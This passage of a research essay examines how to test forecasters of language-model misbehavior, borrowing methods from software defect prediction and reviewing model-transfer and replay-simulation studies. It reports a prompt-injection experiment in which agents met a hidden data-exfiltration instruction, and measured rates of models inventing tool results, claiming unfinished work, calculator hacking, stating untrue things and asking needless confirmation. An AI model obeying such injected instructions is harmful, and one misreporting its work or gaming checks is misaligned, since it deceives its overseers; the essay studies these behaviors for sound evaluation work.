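That comparison gave the two methods different workloads. EASC flagged every module with a predicted defect probability above 0.5, while ManualDown flagged the largest half of all modules. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared them again on newer data, with each flagging 20% of modules. ManualDown had a slightly higher F1 and a slightly lower false positive rate, although the modules it flagged contained slightly more code. Across eight predictors, the ranking at the usual thresholds was almost unrelated to the ranking at equal workload (correlation 0.12).

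Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a testing framework called MATTER. Its baseline, ONE, sorts modules from largest to smallest, then moves the largest ones, which together hold 20% of the code, to the end of the list because they take long to read. The framework compares predictors at the same limit, either 20% of the modules or 20% of the code. It scores them by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), defective modules found per unit of effort, and effort wasted before finding the first defective module.

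They tested four trained predictors on 179 versions of 67 projects. Three had ranked highest in an earlier benchmark, and the fourth, KSETE, dates from 2021.

| Predictor | Median MCC, 20% of modules | Median MCC, 20% of code | Median effort wasted before the first defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE (size only) | 0.219 | 0.145 | 0.0% |
| CamargoCruz09-NB | 0.217 | 0.157 | 0.9% |
| Amasaki15-NB | 0.222 | 0.155 | 1.1% |
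| Peters15-NB | 0.209 | 0.160 | 0.8% |
| KSETE | 0.145 | 0.108 | 1.3% |

In the statistical tests, ONE did about as well as the three benchmark winners on MCC and on defects found per unit of effort. ONE reached the first defect sooner, and KSETE was clearly worse on MCC. ManualDown had the highest median MCC (0.268) when each method selected 20% of modules, but it selected the largest modules, so it found the fewest defects per unit of code read. These results cover only cross-project predictors that Liu and colleagues could run themselves, and are weak evidence about predictors trained on a project's own history.

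The lack of progress was hard to see because papers compared their models against different baselines. Liu and colleagues reviewed 11 papers published in two leading journals between 2017 and 2022, each proposing a new model and reporting that it beat its rivals. The papers used more than 30 baselines in total, and no baseline appeared in all 11. Elaborate baselines are also easy to reproduce badly, whereas a size rule gives the same score on the same test data whoever runs it. One elaborate baseline scored 0.283 in one paper and much higher in three others, on the same measure and the same five projects.

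### Simple rules for misbehavior

Forecasters of misbehavior need rivals that are equally cheap. Three suggest themselves:

- Length. If a data set combines long jailbreak prompts with short everyday questions, a rule that flags long inputs may separate them well without any knowledge of the model.
- Topic. The rule gives each input the misbehavior rate that its topic had in the training data.
- Apparent harmfulness. A person or a language model rates the request without seeing how the tested model responds to it.

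A probe that cannot beat these rules may have learned only what kind of request it is reading. (When the target is a new version of a model, the previous version's rate is a further baseline.)

A Microsoft study, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), provides data for testing two of the rules. Annotators wrote 1,250 short prompts, which went to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. Annotators then rated each prompt and each answer separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale of safe, low, medium and high. Anything rated above safe counts as harmful here.

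| | Harmful answer | Safe answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rated harmful | 109 | 745 | 854 |
| Prompt rated safe | 32 | 364 | 396 |
| Total | 141 | 1,109 | 1,250 |

A rule that flags every harmful prompt does only slightly better than flagging prompts at random. It flags 68% of all prompts and catches 109 of the 141 harmful answers, a recall of 0.773. Flagging the same number of prompts at random would catch about 96. The rule's precision is 0.128, barely above the base rate of 0.113. Its AUROC is 0.55 and its MCC is 0.07.

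A rule based on topic does better. Each of the 854 harmful prompts belongs to only one of the four categories. Sexual prompts drew a harmful answer of the same kind in 47 of 189 cases, or 25%, compared with 7% to 11% in the other categories. Flagging only the sexual prompts would therefore catch at least 47 harmful answers, while flagging 189 harmful prompts at random would catch about 24. The MCC rises to about 0.18. Because this rule is based on these results, it would need a test on new prompts. Still, beating only the harmfulness rule on these data would be very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The data are of little use for testing a rule based on length, because no prompt is longer than 500 characters.

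The harmfulness rule also misses harmful answers to safe prompts. In 40 cases the answer was more severe than the prompt, and in 32 of those the prompt was rated safe. One prompt stated only that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The model described how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and annotators rated the answer as medium violence. No filter for harmful-looking prompts would flag such an input. Of the 32 answers to safe prompts, however, 29 were rated low and none high. Of the 46 answers rated medium or high, 43 came from prompts that the rule would have flagged. The rule is therefore a stronger baseline for a developer who cares only about severe harm, though it still flags two-thirds of the prompts.

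The ratings describe content, which is not quite the same as misbehavior. For example, the thumbscrew answer breaks no rule under a policy that allows historical explanation.

The annotators wrote their prompts to cover every category and severity level, so the 11.3% rate of harmful answers doesn't estimate the rate in real use. Recall also depends on the mix of prompts. If 99% of real prompts were safe, and safe and harmful prompts drew harmful answers at the rates in the table (8.1% and 12.8%), the rule's recall would fall from 77% to under 2%, because nearly all harmful answers would come from safe prompts. Ordinary safe prompts probably draw far fewer harmful answers than safe prompts written for a study of harm, so the real recall would be higher, but these data don't show by how much.

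The rule's value also depends on the model. Hu and colleagues sent 600 public prompts to six models. Grok 4 answered harmfully on 27.0% of the harmful prompts and 14.0% of the safe ones. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 7.4% and 8.6%, so flagging harmful prompts would have been slightly worse than flagging at random. When Hu and colleagues checked the GPT-5 grader that supplied these labels against the human ratings, only 23% of its harm labels on answers were correct. The small difference for gpt-oss-120b could easily be noise. Still, developers should run the baselines again for every model they test.

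### Training on the past and testing on the future

Researchers often test a predictor by cross-validation. They split the data at random into parts, then test the predictor on each part after training it on the others. When the data span several years of software releases, this can mean training on code from 2010 to predict bugs in code from 2009. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, called this time travel and tested how defect prediction models perform without it.

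Researchers sorted releases of 14 open-source projects from 1999 to 2009 into six-month periods. At each dividing date, they trained five cross-project predictors on earlier releases, skipped one period, and tested the predictors on later releases. The gap gives people time to find the bugs in the training code. The researchers also varied how many periods the training and test sets covered.

Scores depended heavily on the dividing date. One predictor had an F1 above 0.8 at one date and around 0.35 at the next, six months later. The order of the predictors also changed, and only one ranked at the top on average in every version of the experiment. That predictor needs no old defect labels. It marks a module as suspicious when many of the module's metrics are above the project's median, so it closely resembles the size rules.

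Time travel did not inflate the average scores much. Mean F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 across the five predictors in the time-ordered tests, and from 0.39 to 0.49 with cross-validation. AUROC was fairly stable over time, and part of the variation in F1 probably comes from changes in the base rate. In one release 99% of the classes were defective, and in another only 4% were. A rule that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.99 on the first and 0.07 on the second. The experiment gives stronger evidence that an average over all periods can hide very poor scores in some of them.

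For misbehavior, the inputs change as people find new uses for a model and new jailbreaks spread. A random split puts examples of the same new jailbreak into both the training and test sets, so it can't show how the forecaster would have done on the day the jailbreak first appeared. The developer can test this by training on inputs from before a chosen date and testing on inputs from after it, repeating this for several dates and reporting the base rate each time. Unlike with code, the developer doesn't need to wait for failures to surface, but a short gap between the two periods keeps a single conversation from falling into both. The flagging threshold, the topic rates and any recalibration must also come from the earlier inputs. Keeping the model fixed throughout separates changes in what users send from changes in the model.

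### Copies, contradictions and paraphrases

Sun, Li and Sun (2018), in *An empirical study of public data quality problems in cross project defect*, found identical rows in 52 of the 65 data sets in the collection from which Bangash and colleagues drew their releases. In 28 of the data sets, some rows had the same measurements but opposite labels. Releases of the same project also overlap. For example, two consecutive versions of Camel, with 1,837 rows in total, had 863 identical rows. Like rebalancing before the split, this duplication can put copies of test rows in the training data.

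Sun and colleagues removed the duplicates and contradictions and retested nine combinations of learner and training-data selection. The average change in F1 ranged from a 2% fall to a 20% rise, and in AUROC from a 3% fall to a 3% rise. Scores on some individual data sets changed much more, in both directions. The faults had therefore made the scores unreliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Contradictions can lower a score because when two identical rows have opposite labels, a predictor must get one of them wrong.

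This cleaning method would be a mistake for misbehavior data, because a model's answers vary and the same prompt can correctly have both labels. Deleting such pairs would remove the inputs with intermediate risks and make the test too easy. It is better to merge the copies into one input and record how many of its answers were misbehavior.

Paraphrases split between training and test data can inflate a forecaster's score, and they are harder to spot than exact copies. Suppose a developer has 500 requests in 20 wordings each and puts a random 80% of the 10,000 inputs into the training set. Each test input then has about 15 paraphrases in the training data, so the forecaster can do well by recognizing the request and repeating its average risk. The developer can prevent this by training on all wordings of 400 requests and testing on all wordings of the other 100. The uncertainty ranges should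 then reflect 100 independent requests, not 2,000 inputs. Prompts built from the same jailbreak template and successive turns of one conversation should be grouped in the same way.

### How common these problems are

Such lapses are common in defect prediction. In *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 101 of the estimated 1,585 experiments published between 2019 and 2023 for nine kinds of problem. They found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none, and they saw no sign of improvement over the five years.

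Some of the nine, such as a paper being behind a paywall, don't affect whether its results are right, but others do. In 24 papers, the researchers hadn't tested on unseen data, and in another 7 the auditors couldn't tell whether they had. In 43, nothing showed whether the predictor did better than guessing. In 59, the results gave a typical score but not how much it varied, so an average could hide a bad six months. Only 19 papers linked to their code. Two papers contained phrases such as "novel insects" for "new bugs", a sign that someone had used machine translation to disguise copied text.

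Reporting many results in one paper adds another risk, which is that some differences will look real by chance. A typical study compared 5 learning methods on 10 data sets with 3 scores, which gives 150 results to choose from. The 46 papers that used significance tests ran a median of 24 each. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, 24 tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result 71% of the time. Eighteen of the 46 papers made no correction for this. A developer who tries many probes, layers and thresholds on the same test inputs and reports the best combination runs the same risk.

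### A protocol for testing a misbehavior forecaster

1. Before looking at any results, write down the rule that defines misbehavior, the grader, the main score and the number of inputs that reviewers can check.
2. Collect dated inputs from the setting where the forecast will be used. If annotators or a language model wrote some of them, report those separately.
3. Merge exact copies, keeping the count of good and bad answers. Group paraphrases, prompts from a shared template and turns of the same conversation.
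4. Choose several dividing dates. For each, train on the earlier inputs, leave a gap and test on the later ones. Score later inputs from groups already seen in training separately, since real users do repeat old requests but success on them says little about new ones.
5. Score the simple rules on the same test inputs: the base rate, length, topic, apparent harmfulness, and a logistic regression that combines the last three.
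6. Let the forecaster and each rule flag the same number of inputs, and compare how much misbehavior they catch. If reviewers must read whole conversations, repeat the comparison with equal reading time, because a method that favors long conversations costs more per flag.
7. Report every period separately, with uncertainty ranges calculated by resampling whole groups.
8. Make all choices about features and thresholds on the training inputs, run the final test once, and publish the code.

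## Whether forecasters transfer to new inputs and other models

A developer who has tested a forecaster on one model will want to keep using it when users' requests change or a new version of the model appears. Software engineers have attempted a similar transfer since the 2000s with cross-project defect prediction, in which a predictor trained on one software project is used on another. The results have mostly been poor, for reasons that also apply to forecasts of misbehavior.

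### Defect predictors on unfamiliar projects

*Cross-project defect prediction*, published by Zimmermann and four colleagues in 2009, presents the field's best-known experiment. The researchers collected 28 data sets from 12 software systems, including the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. They trained a predictor on one data set and tested it on another in 622 combinations, leaving out impossible ones such as using Eclipse 3.0 to predict bugs in the older Eclipse 2.1. They counted a prediction as a success if its precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622, or 3.4%, succeeded.

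This criterion was hard to meet even for predictors trained and tested on the same project. Zimmermann also lists six of these, and four would have failed it. One based on code complexity, for example, had a precision of 79.3% but a recall of only 66.0%. Changing projects therefore can't explain all 601 failures, and some of the failed predictors may still have been useful.

Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. A predictor trained on Firefox did well on Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04 on Firefox, so it flagged only about 7 pieces of code for every 100 defective ones. A threshold that suited Internet Explorer may have been too high for Firefox, in which case lowering it would have caught more bugs.

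Similarity of purpose was a weak guide to whether a predictor trained on one system would work on another. Accuracy was higher when both systems belonged to the same domain, but precision and recall were not significantly different. Recall was lower when both used the same programming languages. Zimmermann and colleagues used such comparisons to build decision trees that help teams choose a training project, and the best group of pairs reached a recall of 0.728. By the same logic, two customer service chatbots may misbehave on quite different inputs even though they do the same job.

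The difficulty of the task depends on what data the predictor can learn from. Herbold (2017), in *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction*, distinguishes strict prediction, which uses only data from other projects, from two easier settings that add either data from older versions of the target project or some labeled data from the target version. For a language model, the equivalents are a forecaster trained only on data from other models, one that also uses data from the model's previous version, and one that also uses some labels from the new version.

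Herbold reviewed 50 studies but could not rank their methods, because the studies used different data, classifiers and scores. *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) therefore reran 24 methods under strict conditions on 85 software products. A 2009 method by Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu performed best. It rescales the features by taking the logarithm of each metric and shifting the values so that the old and new projects have the same median. If the median file has 50 lines in the old project and 200 in the new one, the method treats a 100-line file from the old project roughly like a 400-line file in the new one.

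A method by Turhan and others also ranked near the top. For each module in the new project, it finds the ten most similar modules in the old projects, and it trains only on the modules it finds.

These methods helped only slightly. Even the best seldom reached 0.75 on all three of recall, precision and accuracy, and Herbold and colleagues concluded that cross-project prediction was not yet good enough for practical use. In tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the top-ranked method was one of the three that did only about as well as a size rule.

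*A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction* (Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna, 2017) combined the evidence from 30 studies. Selecting training data and processing features both tended to raise recall and lower precision. Lowering the threshold has the same effect, so some of the reported gains may reflect more flagging rather than better ranking. The studies disagreed about whether predictors trained on other projects do worse than those trained on the project's own history. However, Hosseini and colleagues cite companies that successfully used data from fields as different as aerospace to predict defects in telecommunications software and household appliances.

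### Why predictors fail to transfer

Hosseini and colleagues describe cross-project prediction as a case of dataset shift, in which the data a predictor meets in use differ from its training data. Let x stand for an input's features, and let y be 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of meeting an input with features x and outcome y is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change, and so can P(y | x), the relation between features and misbehavior that the forecaster is meant to learn.

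P(x) changes if, for example, users start to send long coding tasks to a model that used to answer mostly short questions. As long as the relation stays the same, the developer can reuse the old labels by giving each training example the weight

P(x) among new inputs / P(x) among old inputs.

If coding tasks made up 10% of the old inputs and make up 40% of the new ones, each old coding task gets a weight of 4, and every other old input gets a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67. Turhan's selection of similar modules is a cruder version of this, with weights of 0 or 1. Neither approach helps with inputs that have no counterpart in the training data, such as a new kind of jailbreak.

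Detecting a change in the inputs is easy because it requires no labels. One method in Herbold and colleagues' benchmark trains a logistic regression to tell an old project's modules from a new project's. If the regression does badly at telling them apart, the two projects are similar and the old one is suitable for training. A developer could compare last month's inputs with this month's in the same way.

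A change in P(y | x) is more serious because the old labels are then wrong for the new model. No weighting can correct them, and only labels from the new model can reveal the change. For example, more safety training may teach a model to refuse a type of request it used to answer, so a feature that once indicated high risk now indicates almost none. An update can also add risk where there was none, as when calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

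The base rate of misbehavior can also change. In the simplest case, the features of harmless inputs and of inputs that lead to misbehavior stay the same. The developer can then correct the forecasts much as after undersampling, by multiplying the odds of each forecast by the new base rate's odds divided by the old base rate's odds. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a forecast of 2% becomes about 0.2%, and the ranking of inputs stays the same.

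However, updates rarely reduce all misbehavior evenly. Suppose 80 of every 100 misbehaviors come from role-play prompts, and new safety training removes nine-tenths of those but none of the others. That leaves 8 from role-play prompts and 20 from other prompts. The recall of a forecaster that flags all role-play prompts and nothing else would fall from 80% to 29%. Correcting its probabilities for the lower base rate would not restore its recall.

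If users keep sending the same requests after a model is updated, an assessor that reads only the text sees the same features as before, so the update can change only how those features relate to misbehavior. A probe's features can also change, even on identical inputs, because the probe reads the model's activations, which retraining alters. A developer could try to align the two versions by subtracting each version's average activations, much as Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu align the medians of two projects. But this kind of alignment can also remove real differences. If users start sending more harmful requests, for example, shifting the harmfulness ratings back to their old median would hide the increase.

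### Predicting a new model's wrong answers

Most research on transfer between language models is about predicting wrong answers. Early work by Pacchiardi and colleagues in 2024 shows that a new model may need few labels, but also that the approach can break down quickly. One of their two test collections had 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 data sets. They trained and tuned their generic assessor on ten OpenAI models no more advanced than GPT-3.5, then tested it on four versions of GPT-4.

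An assessor built specifically for one of the GPT-4 versions needed that version's results on 26,270 questions. The generic assessor needed results on only about 100 reference questions, and adding more brought little improvement. On new questions from the same mix, its AUROC was usually only slightly lower than that of an assessor built for one model. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

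Predictions generally became much worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues held out whole types of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. They tested seven such splits across their two collections. In four of them, the generic assessor predicted less well than a simpler one that ignored either the new model's results or those of all the earlier models. On arithmetic, one version of the generic assessor had an AUROC below 0.4 in at least one case, which is worse than guessing. Even assessors trained on the new model's results did poorly on some splits, so the change in questions caused much of the decline.

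Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar questions, but part of the difficulty came from their assessors' use of a numerical summary of each question's text. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues got better results on unfamiliar tasks in 2025 by rating what each question demands.

A reference set for misbehavior would need a different design. If a model misbehaves on 35 inputs in 100,000, there is about a 97% chance that 100 random inputs will produce no misbehavior. Nearly every version would then have the same results, so the assessor could not tell them apart. The developer would have to choose inputs on which earlier versions differed and sample many responses to each.

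*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 difficult tasks in mathematics, knowledge, coding and following instructions into 25 clusters, based mainly on which of 18 models failed them. It then held out each model in turn, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and predicted which clusters the held-out model would mostly fail.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go by what most other models did | 0.74 | 0.73 |
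| Combine the five most similar models | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Copy the single most similar model | 0.88 | 0.82 |

So the best evidence about a new model came from its closest relative rather than from the average of all models. This is encouraging for developers, who usually have the previous version to compare with. But the results varied widely between models. When Saban combined the five most similar models, the AUROC was between 0.947 and 1.000 for six well-tested commercial models, but only 0.51 for the open model Yi-34B. Saban attributes the gap to missing results for the older open models. It probably also helped that each of the six commercial models had another model from the same company in the set, as GPT-4o had GPT-4o-mini.

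These forecasts are for clusters of tasks, not single inputs. If a model fails 60% of the tasks in a 50-task cluster, a correct forecast of that rate still doesn't identify which 30 it will fail. The held-out models were also about as capable as the others, whereas a new release is often stronger than every earlier model. Saban cites work by Zhang and others in which predictions based on similar models became worse for models much stronger than those in the training set.

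### Predicting when agents will fail

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) tested transfer between models on the same tasks. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as customer service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecommunications company. The researchers represented each run as a path through a small set of states, one for each kind of action, such as looking up a booking. A classifier used features of this path, such as how often the run visited each state and how unusual its steps were, to predict whether the run had failed.

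The classifier was trained on one model's runs, then tested on other runs by the same model or on runs by another model. The four models gave 12 pairs of different training and test models for each company.

| Setting | AUROC, same model | AUROC, another model | Average loss | Range across the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.154 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.068 | 0.54–0.79 |
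| Telecommunications | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.051 | 0.82–0.99 |

The average loss is moderate, but a developer with only one new model could see a much larger loss, since forecasts for the worst pairs were close to chance. Some of the spread between pairs is probably noise, because there were only about 200 airline runs per model. The models mostly took the same kinds of steps in the same order, perhaps because they shared the same tools and instructions. They differed in how often they took each step and in which patterns led to failure.

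A change of task can hurt a forecaster's performance more than a change of model. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) used six collections of agent runs covering customer service, programming and web browsing. For each collection, Zhao trained a logistic regression on the other five and tested it on that one. One version used only the length of a run, measured by its number of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents.

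Run length predicted failure on four of the held-out collections. On the other two, tau-bench (customer service) and SWE-Gym (programming), its AUROC fell below 0.5, so the runs rated as riskier were less likely to fail. When Zhao trained and tested within a single collection, length had an AUROC of 0.62 on tau-bench and 0.66 on SWE-Gym, so it was still informative there, but its relation to failure had reversed. This may be because a long run sometimes means an agent is stuck and a short one sometimes means it gave up early, and the more common kind of failure depends on the task.

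A reversal like this is worse than having no forecast, because reviewers who follow the forecast check the safest runs first. No reweighting of the old data would have prevented the reversal, but a modest number of labels from the new collection would have revealed it.

Zhao also tested features that describe how much each step relies on the results of earlier ones. With logistic regression, these features predicted better than chance on all six held-out collections, but with two other learning methods they fell below chance on some. It is also unclear what the features measure. Within a single collection, they predicted no better than a fake version in which each step relied on the same number of earlier steps, but the wrong ones. In the transfer tests, the real features' largest lead over the fake ones reversed when Zhao also removed related collections from the training data. Related collections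 can therefore make a transfer test too easy, just as paraphrases of the same request can.

The predictors in both studies used features of a run that had already happened, whereas a forecaster has only the input. They also mostly predicted whether an agent failed its task, not whether it broke a rule.

### How little is known about misbehavior

Few studies, if any, train a misbehavior forecaster on one version of a model and test it on the next. Similarly few apply a misbehavior probe to successive versions of a model produced by fine-tuning (further training), or measure how an update changes the risk of each input. A developer who keeps using an old forecaster after an update is therefore relying mainly on evidence about wrong answers and failed tasks.

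There is direct evidence that the kinds of input that raise the risk of misbehavior differ between models. In the Microsoft data from Hu and colleagues, for example, harmful prompts were riskier than safe ones for Grok 4 but not for gpt-oss-120b.

Saban's experiments with attacks on agents show a larger difference. The agents did a series of software tasks in an isolated test environment, and the last stage contained a hidden instruction to send data out. Saban recorded whether the agent ran the network command and whether a language-model grader judged the attack successful. Each Claude result is based on 30 runs, and each GPT result on 90.

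| Attack and model | Command run | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Split into steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 0% |
| Split into steps, GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |
| Split into steps, GPT-5.4-mini | 98% | 96% |
| Hidden among demanding work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden among demanding work, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 73% |
| Hidden among demanding work, GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 96% |

A forecaster that had learned the true risk of the split attack from GPT-5.4 would have predicted 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three times the measured rate. The same forecast would have been nearly right for the smaller version of GPT-5.4. These results cover only a few attack types and three models, so they can't establish a general rate of transfer, but they are consistent with Saban's finding that the most closely related model is the best predictor.

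The grader's errors also varied by model and attack. On the split attack, it missed every successful attack on Claude but caught most of those on GPT-5.4. In the attack hidden among demanding work, the agents only described the malicious script or wrote it out without running it, but the grader still marked most attempts as successful. A forecaster trained on the grader's labels could therefore appear to transfer well or badly because of grading errors rather than the agents' behavior. The same could happen after an ordinary model update if the new version phrases its refusals differently.

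Average rates can't fill this gap, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 1,000 inputs each have a risk of 2%, and an update lowers the risk to 1% on 900 of them and raises it to 10% on the other 100. The average falls only to 1.9%, so the old forecast of 2% for every input still looks well calibrated overall. But the 100 riskier inputs now account for more than half of the expected misbehavior, and the forecast doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

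### Checking a forecaster after an update

Checking how well a forecaster ranks inputs by risk on a new model version requires many examples of misbehavior. By a standard approximation, if the true AUROC is 0.85 and harmless inputs are plentiful, 25 misbehaving inputs give a 95% interval of about ±0.09. That is as large as the average drop in AUROC when forecasters were moved between models in Cho and colleagues' tests. With 100 misbehaving inputs, the interval narrows to about ±0.05. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, a random sample would need about 284,000 inputs to include 100 cases. The following procedure therefore starts with checks that need less data.

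1. Keep the forecaster, its threshold and the grader unchanged for the first comparison. Otherwise it will be unclear whether a change in the scores comes from the new model.
2. Compare recent inputs with the training inputs by training a classifier to tell them apart. For a probe, also compare the two versions' activations on identical inputs. Neither comparison needs labels.
3. Run both versions on a fixed reference set of a few hundred inputs, sampling each input about 100 times. Include many inputs with intermediate risks, where a change is easiest to see, and some that the old version always handled safely. List the inputs whose risk rose most, and resample those to rule out chance.
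4. Have people check a sample of the new version's answers, including some that the grader passed as harmless. Where the grader's error rates have changed, correct the labels before blaming the forecaster.
5. Collect labels on recent inputs, for example by replaying recorded conversations. To save labeling, draw more heavily from inputs with high forecasts and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Keep a random sample of inputs with low forecasts as well, since a new kind of misbehavior is likely to appear there.
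6. Score the old forecaster against the simple rules and against the previous version's measured risks. Do this separately for each topic and each kind of misbehavior, because a reversal in one topic can disappear in the average.
7. Choose a response from the table below, and test any repaired forecaster on inputs that played no part in the repair.

| Result on the new version | Likely cause | Response |
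|---|---|---|
| The ranking holds, but the odds are too high or too low by a similar factor everywhere | The base rate changed | Correct the odds and reset the threshold |
| The ranking is worse only on new kinds of input | The inputs changed | Label some of those inputs and retrain |
| The ranking is worse on familiar inputs | The relation changed or, for a probe, the activations did | Retrain on labels from the new version |
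| AUROC is clearly below 0.5 for a topic | The relation reversed | Stop using the forecasts for that topic until a retrained forecaster passes the test |
| There are too few cases of misbehavior to tell | Any of these, or no change | Treat the old forecasts as untested, and don't use a low forecast as a reason to skip testing |

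## Forecasting a new version by replaying recorded conversations

Developers can avoid much of the transfer problem by measuring the new version's behavior directly on inputs users sent to the current one. Williams and colleagues tested their replay method, deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

### The procedure

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
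2. Cut each conversation right after the sampled message, discarding the old model's reply and everything later. What remains is one input.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list.
5. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehavior, then grade the replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
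6. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

If the same graders are used throughout, a change in grading can't explain a gap between forecast and outcome. But false alarms that raise the forecast and observed rates equally make the forecast look more accurate than it is. If the true rates are 2 and 8 per 100,000 and the grader adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 to each, the measured rates are about 12 and 18, so a fourfold error looks like a 1.5-fold error.

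The replay also stops after one reply, so it misses how users would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products. The rates may differ in the excluded conversations.

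The graders looked for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work the model has not done. They also include the model mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested, which does not break a rule in itself.

### Whether a behavior becomes more or less common

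Four releases allow three forecasts, one for each new version after GPT-5. Williams and colleagues made the first two after the fact. To predict whether a behavior would become more common, they compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so errors affecting both equally would cancel out.

The rival method used challenging prompts, which are real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on them in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. The prompts cover nine categories of forbidden content, so there are 27 comparisons across the three new versions.

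The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes this large.

There are only 13 cases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. In five of the 13, the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of those five concern extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, both close to chance.

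Williams and colleagues also used the challenging prompts to forecast actual misbehavior rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating the share of challenging prompts a model failed to its real misbehavior rate. Each line has two adjustable constants and rests on only three earlier models, so this is a fragile baseline. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about nonviolent crime, so the baseline forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation was closer than the baseline in six of the nine categories.

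### The last version's rate as a baseline

A developer can also assume that each rate will stay the same. This requires only measuring the current model, and it proved hard to beat. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
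| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories. But the main test, which Williams and colleagues had registered before seeing the outcomes, used the average logarithmic loss over all categories. By that measure the simulation was slightly worse than the old rate, so the test did not support the hypothesis that the simulation is better (p = 0.66).

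This result comes largely from three categories. The simulation did much worse on calculator hacking and on presenting untrue statements as true, and better by almost as much on invented tool results. The differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancel out. The loss function also gives more weight to common behaviors. Being wrong by a factor of two adds about 100 times as much to the loss at 300 cases per 100,000 as at 3, so the score depends little on accuracy in rare but serious categories such as extremism.

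The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favors the simulation, because those 11 are the categories where the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be.

Before deployment, a developer can check whether the forecast differs from the old version's rate. In the published figures, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 or more in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, calculator hacking and presenting untrue statements as true), the forecast was a large improvement, but the behavior became more common. For harassment, comparing replays of the old and new versions would have avoided this error. A replay of GPT-5.2 gave a rate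 of 37.6, well below the measured 56.0, so nearly all of the forecast drop came from the replay itself.

Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some behaviors are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. On the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error was also nearly the same, at a factor of about 1.5 for each.

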